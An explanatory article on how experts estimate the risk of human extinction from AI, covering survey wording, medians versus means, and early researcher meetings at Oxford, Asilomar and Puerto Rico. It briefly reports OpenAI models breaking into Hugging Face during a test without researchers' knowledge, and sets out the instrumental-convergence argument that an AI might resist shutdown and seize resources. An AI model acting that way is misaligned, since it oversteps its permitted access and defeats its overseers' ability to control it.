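# What experts say about extinction risk from AI, and what international meetings have done with it

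## What is meant by extinction risk from AI, and who counts as an expert on it?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Researchers have surveyed one another about this risk since 2008, usually asking for a percentage, and governments have discussed it at international summits since 2023. It reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that the leading firms were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to keep AI systems in line with human values, shared his concern and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). To interpret such an estimate, a reader needs to know which outcome and period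 it covers, and what the person who gave it is in a position to know.

### The outcomes and their names

Surveys often group extinction with severe disempowerment, a permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. People would still be alive, perhaps even in comfort, but they could no longer change who or what governs them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes both outcomes as existential risks, meaning threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential, and its examples include a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Disempowerment does not require machines to rebel. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), describes how several systems of society could each drift away from human influence and together leave people disempowered.

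Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm that humanity could survive, but authors differ widely on how large the harm must be. Grey and Segerie put it at roughly 10% of the world's population affected. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts, experienced forecasters and the public, asks about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of people, or about 800 million, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek in 2026. A panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers used a much lower threshold of more than one million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A single hurricane can cause losses that large. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach catastrophe by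 2030, but because its threshold is so low, that finding has almost no bearing on extinction.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop or correct them any longer. It is one way a disaster might happen, and it could end in extinction, disempowerment or something people survive. Extinction could also happen without loss of control, for instance if someone used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen. Journalists easily confuse the two. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), for example, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who was talking about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

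The most common misreading is to treat results from the surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, as probabilities of extinction alone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% in 2023 when asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who thinks there is a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 4% chance that humanity survives without power would answer 5%, as would one who puts the full 5% on everyone dying. A respondent's probability of extinction could therefore be anywhere from zero up to the answer they gave.

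Gizmodo nevertheless reported that the survey gave a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This wording omits disempowerment and adds loss of control. Grace and colleagues asked a different set of respondents about human inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the next survey in the series, is more careful and explicitly warns that the figures are not the chance of extinction alone.

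Outside surveys, people in the field use a looser figure called p(doom), a person's own probability of an existential disaster from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, at effectively zero. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but people often give a p(doom) without a date or a definition, and they seldom make clear whether they are assuming that superhuman AI will be built. Someone who thinks superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and that disaster has a 20% chance if it does, can honestly answer either 20% or 10%. (The 10% leaves out disasters from weaker systems, which would raise it.) Dates can also change in reporting. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article says AI might wipe out humanity "this decade", while Hubinger's estimate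 in the text is for the next ten years.

Two more terms describe how capable the AI would have to be. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is AI Impacts' name for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, even if no one adopts them. Survey respondents also estimate when full automation of labour will be feasible, meaning that machines could take over every occupation. They place it decades later than HLMI, although the two sound nearly the same.

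Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no fixed definition, but it usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Field told his respondents to think of systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 using a less demanding definition, the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In that poll, 22% said AGI already exists, a claim that would be much harder to defend under Field's definition.

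### The case for worry and the case against

AI companies are trying to build systems that are more capable than people and act with little supervision. The worry is that such a system may end up pursuing a goal nobody intended, because developers cannot write down everything they want from it. Grace and colleagues put to their respondents a formulation of this problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Almost any goal is easier for a system to reach if it stays switched on and controls more money, energy and computing power, a tendency that safety researchers call instrumental convergence. People are in its way because they need many of the same resources and might try to switch it off. The system need not be malicious. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, who once wrote that the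 more probable danger is a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way". If the system is also better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, then on this argument people would fail to stop it and would have no second chance.

Others find this speculative, because it concerns machines that nobody has built. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over whether AGI will transform society depends more on beliefs about history and technological change than on technical knowledge. Among the 111 AI experts whom Field surveyed, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn a misbehaving system off. The second view has become harder to hold without qualification since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models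 had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test and without the knowledge of the researchers running it. The break-in is evidence that AI systems can take harmful steps nobody asked for, but not that they have a drive to survive or the power to overcome humanity. A separate complaint, from critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is that talk of speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights, which could be true even if the distant danger were real.

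### Who gives the estimates

Nobody has experience of an AI catastrophe on this scale, so expertise here always means knowledge of something adjacent.

Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences are the largest group. They know how AI systems work and how fast the field has moved. Grace and colleagues, who surveyed authors from six leading publication venues, acknowledge that their respondents may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI. Many are also unfamiliar with the arguments they are judging. In Field's sample, most of it academic, 63% had either never heard the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. Their interests could lead them to understate the risk, since their grants and standing depend on the field's reputation and public alarm could bring restrictions on their work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting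 and Scenario Analysis (2026)* lists the possible over-representation of researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve as a weakness of expert surveys. However, respondents have little reason to distort their answers when a survey doesn't publish names next to them.

Staff of AI companies see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders do not, but they are hard to reach through conference papers. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts expects researchers at the leading companies to be underrepresented in its latest sample, because those companies publish less than they used to. Their salaries, and often the value of their shares, depend on the technology, so one would expect them to offer reassurance. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fisher and Severini, argues instead that some executives warn of disaster because regulation would protect them from new competitors.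 Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of playing down the power of what they build. Giving up a job to issue a warning suggests that a person is sincere, but it does not make their estimate more accurate.

AI safety researchers study how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals and how people might supervise those systems. They know the arguments for extinction risk best. Those in Field's survey were somewhat less familiar than other respondents with the harder parts of machine learning, but there were only about ten of them, so this is weak evidence. Many people go into AI safety because they are already worried, and its funding depends on donors and employers who take the danger seriously. High estimates from this group therefore partly reflect who joins it. The group also overlaps with company staff, so a survey that sorts people by employer will count someone like Hubinger differently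 from one that sorts them by subject.

Professional forecasters look for comparable past events, state probabilities and revise them as news arrives. The best known are superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Most know less about AI than the other groups. Their reputations depend on accuracy, which gives them a reason to forecast carefully when someone checks the results, as the Forecasting Research Institute does when its participants' predictions come due. That incentive is missing for extinction forecasts, because no one could check a 1% forecast if everyone died, and most people who answer a question about 2100 will die before then. It is unknown whether skill on short-range questions carries over to a long-range question about something unprecedented.

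Some studies define expertise more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, the study behind the panel of 272, admitted anyone with two years in a relevant role, such as a post at a policy think tank or a government AI agency, or with three substantive research contributions. Fisher and Severini also want a broader definition, because they think much of the disagreement is not technical. This view has some merit, since an engineer has no special knowledge of how governments behave in a crisis. But with a broader definition, readers can infer less from the phrase "experts say" about what those experts know.

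### How expert opinion reaches the public

A survey can show how much researchers disagree and, if the organisers repeat a question over the years, whether views have shifted. The result depends on the wording and on who replies. In 2023, 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and no one knows for certain what the rest think. Respondents also answer alone, without having to defend their numbers to anyone.

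At a closed scientific meeting, a small group of experts chosen by the organisers have to defend their views to one another in private. Afterwards they may publish a summary or a joint text. This can show which points the participants could agree on after hearing one another out, but not how common those views are in the field, because the organisers chose who attended. The MIT panel used the Delphi method, a compromise between a survey and a meeting in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds.

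Governments, not scientists, decide the wording of declarations from intergovernmental summits such as the one at Bletchley Park in 2023. Diplomats negotiate a text that every signatory can accept, so the wording tends to stay close to what the most reluctant signatory will tolerate. A declaration that mentions catastrophic harm is therefore evidence of what states were willing to sign, and a later one may leave it out for reasons of trade or diplomacy, even if researchers' beliefs haven't changed.

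In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures show that prominent people were willing to be publicly associated with the statement. They do not show what other researchers thought, or how likely the signatories considered extinction, since someone who puts the risk at 1% can sign as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the warnings of "scientists and experts" who had called on the world to act. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the signatories' view as the uniform judgment of a profession that was, and remains, deeply divided.

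## How did researchers discuss the risk at their own meetings before 2023?

Before governments took an interest, researchers discussed extinction from AI mainly with one another, at a few conferences in Oxford, California and Puerto Rico. Conference organisers ran the first surveys, polling attendees at the event or writing to them afterwards, so the early results depend heavily on who chose to attend.

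In 1972, before these conferences, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). About half of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs considered it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. These answers aren't directly comparable with later results because they are words rather than probabilities.

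### Oxford, 2008

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hosted a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković brought together contributors to a book they had edited on the subject. The programme covered AI, pandemics, nuclear terrorism, nanotechnology and asteroids. Unlike the later meetings, this one attracted press coverage at the time. IEET's *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), a participant's blog post, mentions advance publicity from CNN and three articles in the magazine *Reason*.

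The organisers also circulated an informal questionnaire asking participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median answer of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI, tied with weapons made with molecular nanotechnology as the highest for any single cause. Participants gave 4% to extinction from all wars together, 2% to an engineered pandemic and 1% to nuclear war. They put the total risk of extinction from any cause at 19%.

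The estimates for AI fall less than those for other risks as the death toll rises. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a million people was 10%, at least a billion 5%, and everyone 5%. For nuclear war, the figures were 30%, 10% and 1%. Participants seem to have thought that an AI disaster large enough to kill a billion people would probably leave no survivors, whereas some people would survive most nuclear wars.

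Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which would have pushed the medians up if some people left a box blank to mean zero. They also don't say how many people replied. All the respondents were attending a conference in Oxford about threats to civilisation.

Participants could also suggest policies, and they disagreed about AI and other new technologies. Some wanted to withhold funding, while others wanted crash programmes so that the technology would end up in the right hands. The day after the conference, the institute and Oxford's Policy Foresight Programme held a workshop for academics and policymakers. The Oxford Martin School announced the workshop's report that August in *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks report published* (2008).

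### Asilomar, 2009

Few of the people at Oxford represented mainstream AI research. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, took up the subject in 2008, when its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members including the chairs, among them Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz. AAAI asked them to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". The wording suggests some impatience with people who worried about AI's future.

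The panel worked by email and telephone for several months in three groups, which covered long-term outcomes, nearer-term problems, and ethics and law. At the end of February 2009 it met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the association, but Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stress that the circumstances were very different. The biologists had suspended some of their experiments because the science was moving so fast, whereas AI researchers openly described progress in their own field as somewhat disappointing.

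The panel considered the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Horvitz and Selman report "overall skepticism" about this and about any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term outcomes suggested a campaign to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Members still saw value in research on checking how complex systems will behave, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely it was.

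The interim report is useful but limited evidence of what AI researchers thought in 2009. It contains no vote or probabilities, and it states the panel's scepticism without giving the arguments behind it. Six members presented the findings that July at IJCAI (2009), a large AI conference. The panel's more lasting result was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running series of reports on AI and society, which Horvitz (2014) traces back to the panel in a document of the same name.

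### The Müller and Bostrom survey, 2012–13

By then several people had polled conference audiences about when machines would match humans, and the answers varied with the audience. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI, 41% of the 123 participants who answered said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, the median date 21 attendees gave for a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test, in which it must pass for human in conversation, was 2040. The audiences differed as well as the questions. Many at Dartmouth were prominent AI researchers, including veterans of the field's founding workshop in 1956, while those at the 2009 meeting had come because they wanted to build general intelligence.

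Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Bostrom tried to do better by asking several groups the same questions. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people:

- participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. Most did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy.
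- participants in two linked Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom organised the smaller one, on its impacts and risks, and hosted the larger.
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI whom they could find and contact.

They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts later used the term for a stricter standard, so dates from the two sources refer to different events.

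| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | "On balance bad" (mean) | "Extremely bad" (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
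| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Across all groups, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of existing by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. These dates exclude people who answered "never" (4% for the 50% mark and 16.5% for the 90% mark), so they slightly overstate the respondents' confidence. The median respondent also gave a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median was 90% among respondents from the general intelligence conferences and 50% among the most-cited authors.

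The last two columns come from a question about the long-run effect on humanity if HLMI is built. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Müller and Bostrom add the two bad outcomes together and conclude that experts see a 31% chance of a bad result. Existential catastrophe accounts for 18% of that 31%, in percentage points, and the rest is for an outcome that is bad but not catastrophic. The 18% covers more than extinction, assumes that HLMI is built, and is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise. The Oxford poll's 5% was a median for extinction alone by 2100, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that concern rose in the four years between them.

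### What recruiting at a conference does to the answer

Müller and Bostrom point to a gap between the "theoretical" groups, meaning both sets of conference-goers, and the "technical" ones. These labels don't fit well, because they also report that the vast majority of participants at the general intelligence conferences did technical work. Both conference groups had chosen to attend a meeting about the nature or future of machine intelligence, run or hosted by the people who later surveyed them. That choice may explain the gap better than a lack of engineering experience does.

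People seldom travel to a conference on a prospect they consider absurd, so surveys of attendees miss confident sceptics. Attendees also know the organisers and are more likely to answer their emails, which gives them more weight in the total. The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies. If the four groups had counted equally, the average for "extremely bad" would have been 14%, and for the Greek researchers and most-cited authors alone it would have been about 7%.

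Attendees of the general intelligence conferences also gave an extremely good outcome a higher probability than any group except the Greek researchers. They put 52% of their probability on extremely good or extremely bad outcomes, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors. Conferences on the subject therefore seem to attract people who expect AI to have enormous effects, good or bad. The Thessaloniki group is harder to explain, because its members were often critical of AI and still put 18% on catastrophe. The groups differed much less on dates, with all four medians for a 50% chance of HLMI falling within ten years of each other.

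The 7% may be biased as well. Only one in ten of the Greek researchers replied, and people who think the subject is nonsense can decline a survey just as they can decline to attend a conference. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote lecture at Thessaloniki, told Müller and Bostrom that even writing such a questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". To find out whether others had declined for the same reason, they pressed 28 non-respondents for an answer, and three replied. Two of the three were most-cited authors, and both expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, but three replies are far too few to show whether the survey was biased. AI Impacts, whose first survey was in 2016, instead questioned researchers who had published machine-learning papers, most of whom had never attended a meeting about extinction.

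### Puerto Rico, 2015

Six years after the AAAI panel, Selman gave a talk on the same question in Puerto Rico. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly, he thought, because machine perception was finally starting to work.

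The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, hosted the Puerto Rico conference. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee with far more standing in AI than the Oxford conference had. Its members included Horvitz, Selman, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook. About 80 people appear in the group photograph, including Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Over two and a half days, participants discussed jobs, the route to human-level AI, the possibility of an intelligence explosion, and law.

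The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could pass on another person's remarks without permission. They did not announce the conference until it had ended. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum used by many people already worried about AI, called the conference a welcome sign of AI risk "going mainstream".

Shortly afterwards the institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with a longer list of topics attached. The Future of Humanity Institute said both reflected many of the priorities attendees had discussed. The title was carefully mild, and researchers could sign the letter without believing that AI might kill anyone.

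The letter led to research funding from the Future of Life Institute. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the programme of a workshop where about 25 recipients presented their work. They were studying how machines might learn human values, how to verify that a system will behave as intended, and how to govern the technology. They included Selman, Tom Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, all members of the sceptical 2009 panel, and Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys. The grants gave established researchers a reason to work on a subject that many of their colleagues had dismissed, though accepting one doesn't show that a researcher shared the funder's fears.

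### Asilomar, 2017

That workshop opened a larger meeting in January 2017, when the institute returned to Asilomar. According to IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, there were 150 participants. They included Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Larry Page and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. This time the organisers wanted a joint text, and the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they produced it. They compiled a list of existing views on how to manage AI, condensed it into draft principles and asked attendees for comments before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups revised the drafts, sometimes producing several rival versions of one principle. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version and kept only those that at least 90% supported.

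The final list in Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has twenty-three principles, most of them about matters such as privacy, legal transparency, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. Five come under "Longer-term Issues". One of these is that AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled, and another is that planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Someone who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can accept that wording, since it would commit them to almost no effort.

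People who sign such a text can still disagree widely. Dan Weld, a signatory and computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. But he told the institute that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy would be counted as a supporter alongside Weld, but he endorsed the principle because he thinks safety researchers should prepare for the worst case.

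More than 5,700 people have since signed the principles, about 1,800 of them AI and robotics researchers. A California Legislature resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), includes them in full, and the institute cited them in its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Organisers used the format again in April 2026, when more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The conference secretariat, not the participants, adopted the resulting principles, according to *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026).

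### Who chose the guests and who paid

The meetings used invitation lists and secrecy so that a researcher who had called the subject hype could listen to Yudkowsky, or admit to second thoughts, without the press reporting it. The presence of well-known colleagues also made it safer to be seen there. At least five of the 25 members of the 2009 panel went to Puerto Rico and at least eight to Asilomar in 2017, and by then the head of DeepMind and Bostrom could discuss superintelligence on the same stage. This is good evidence that the subject had become respectable, but weaker evidence that the meetings made it so, because AI improved rapidly over the same years and Selman gave that as the main reason for the change.

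The obvious objection is that people who were already worried organised and paid for most of these meetings. Tallinn supported the Puerto Rico conference, as did the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, both of which he had co-founded. He also sponsored the 2017 meeting, with Musk, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and an academic centre for the study of intelligence. The organisers invited opponents, and LeCun, who considers the risk negligible, gave a talk. But the organisers decided which questions to discuss and wrote the first drafts of the text. The AAAI panel suggests that conveners can also influence the outcome in the other direction. A professional society with a reputation to protect chose its own members and asked them about "myths", and they gave a reassuring answer.

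In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) make the broader complaint that the 2017 meeting promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a central moral concern, and let the industry set the terms of its own regulation while leaving the public out. (Their attendance figure of over 1,000 cannot be right, since Conn lists fewer than 160 people.) The charge about longtermism seems overstated, since only five of the 23 principles deal with the long term. Their point about the public is harder to answer. They note that organisers of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA returned to Asilomar 25 years later and concluded, along with the other participants, that the model no longer worked, partly because commercial interests had made it difficult to trust scientists to regulate themselves. The same was true of AI by 2017, and the guest list included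 senior figures from Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Baidu.

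## What probability do AI researchers give to human extinction from AI?

AI researchers who answer surveys on the subject typically put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or severe disempowerment at 5% to 10%. Most of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the first round led to the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Grace also writes in the FAQ that misunderstandings of the series have spread, and she partly blames the brief write-up of the 2022 round.

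### Whom AI Impacts asked

In 2016 AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 (21%) of the 1,634 people contacted replied.

Grace's team surveyed researchers from the same two conferences again in the summer of 2022 (NIPS is now called NeurIPS), and 738 took part. In October 2023 the team added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and a journal, JMLR. This time 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those contacted. The team found that researchers from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider eligibility probably doesn't explain differences between the rounds.

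AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio reports that invitations went to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. AI Impacts received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The researchers therefore responded before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and before most of the other events that have put AI risk in the news this year.

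AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2023 round as a rerun of the previous two with nearly identical wording. To keep the survey short, the organisers assign many questions to random subsets of participants, and they often give different subsets different wordings of the same question. Because the subsets are random, a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording rather than from differences between the people.

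Every participant received one broad question about the long-run effects of HLMI. In 2023 each participant also received one of three narrower questions about extinction, which 1,321, 661 and 655 people answered. In 2022 there were only two narrower questions, and the extinction estimates from them are based on answers from 149 and 162 of the 738 participants.

### How the wording changes the answer

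The three narrower questions all begin "What probability do you put on" and end with AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause or the period:

- The general version gives the cause as "future AI advances" and sets no time limit.
- The loss-of-control version gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
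- The 100-year version repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

The broad question is much like Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents assume HLMI will exist and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The table shows the results. The figures up to 2023 are from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 are from Portfolio.

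| Year | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | "Extremely bad", if HLMI exists | – | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | "Extremely bad", if HLMI exists | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2022 | General | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| 2022 | Loss of control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad", if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
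| 2023 | Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 2023 | Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| 2024 | General | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| 2024 | All three versions together | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |

Researchers gave higher probabilities when the question mentioned loss of control. In 2023, the median for that version was twice the median for the general one, and the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so a consistent person who answered both questions could not give loss of control the higher probability. Different people answered the two versions, so chance could explain some of the gap, but it would be unlikely to produce one this large given how many people replied and how widely their answers varied. A more plausible explanation is that people find a disaster easier to believe in once someone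 has described how it would happen. Some respondents may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction is *if* humans cannot control AI, and a higher answer to that would be reasonable.

Setting a time limit made less difference. The mean for the next 100 years was 1.8 points below the mean with no limit, and the median was the same. Respondents may think most of the danger falls within the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

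The broad question produced the lowest mean in 2023, at 9%, although one would expect it to produce the highest, because it assumes that HLMI exists and its worst category could include disasters other than extinction and disempowerment. Everyone received the broad question, including the people who answered the narrower ones. Its mean may be lower partly because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which forced them to think about the good ones, whereas the narrower questions mention only a disaster. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mean for "extremely bad" in 2022 was 14%, much closer to the answers to the narrower questions that year. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or something equivalent, because the answers to the two kinds of question were close, but only the medians were close.

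These differences make it difficult to say whether researchers became more worried between 2022 and 2023. Between the two rounds, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, hundreds of prominent people signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and AI risk became front-page news. Respondents' estimated date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but answers to the general question barely changed, and the mean for "extremely bad" fell. The general question had so few respondents in 2022 that the survey could have missed a change of three or four points in the mean, but there is no sign of a sudden increase in fear.

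*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a lower figure from another team's 2019 survey of 296 researchers who had presented at NeurIPS or ICML. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 2%. The 5% that AI Impacts found in 2016, 2022 and 2023 is therefore less firm than it looks, although 2% and 5% are not far apart for a question this difficult. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues, in which 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That question did not ask for a probability, and humanity could survive a nuclear war, so the result shows only that a substantial minority of these researchers took the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

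### Why the median and the mean are so far apart

In 2023 the general question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Both are correct summaries of the same 1,321 answers.

Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 80%. The median is 5%, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean is the total, 174, divided by ten, or 17.4%. The two most pessimistic researchers contribute 130 of the 174 points, and without them the mean would be 5.5%, close to the median. If the person who said 80% changed their answer to 100%, the mean would rise to 19.4% and the median would stay at 5%.

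The real answers have a similar shape. Nobody can answer below 0%, so people who think the risk is negligible cluster at the bottom, while those who think it is serious spread over a much wider range. A few high answers pull up the mean, so the median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean reflects how worried the most worried people are, which the median ignores, but it can suggest that most researchers would say about 16%, when most gave a lower figure.

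The example also helps to explain the most striking result of the 2024 survey, the doubling of the median for the general question to 10%. If the two researchers in the example who said 5% had said 10% instead, the median would double, but the mean would rise only from 17.4% to 18.4%. Something like this seems to have happened in the survey. People answering such questions favour round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the general question had already said 10% or more, so the median would have reached 10% if about three more in every hundred had done the same. The mean for that question rose by just 2.1 points between the two surveys.

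Combining all three versions gives a similar result. The share who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, and the mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. Researchers probably became a little more worried, but calling them "twice as worried" would be a serious exaggeration. Even the small rise is uncertain, because a smaller share of those invited replied in 2024 and those who dropped out may have been less worried.

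### How widely researchers disagree

Researchers' estimates vary too widely for a single figure to summarize. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania reads a chart from the December 2024 survey as showing that a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 1% or less, while the top quarter put it between 25% and 100%. Portfolio similarly reports that 26% of respondents across the three versions gave a chance of at least 25%.

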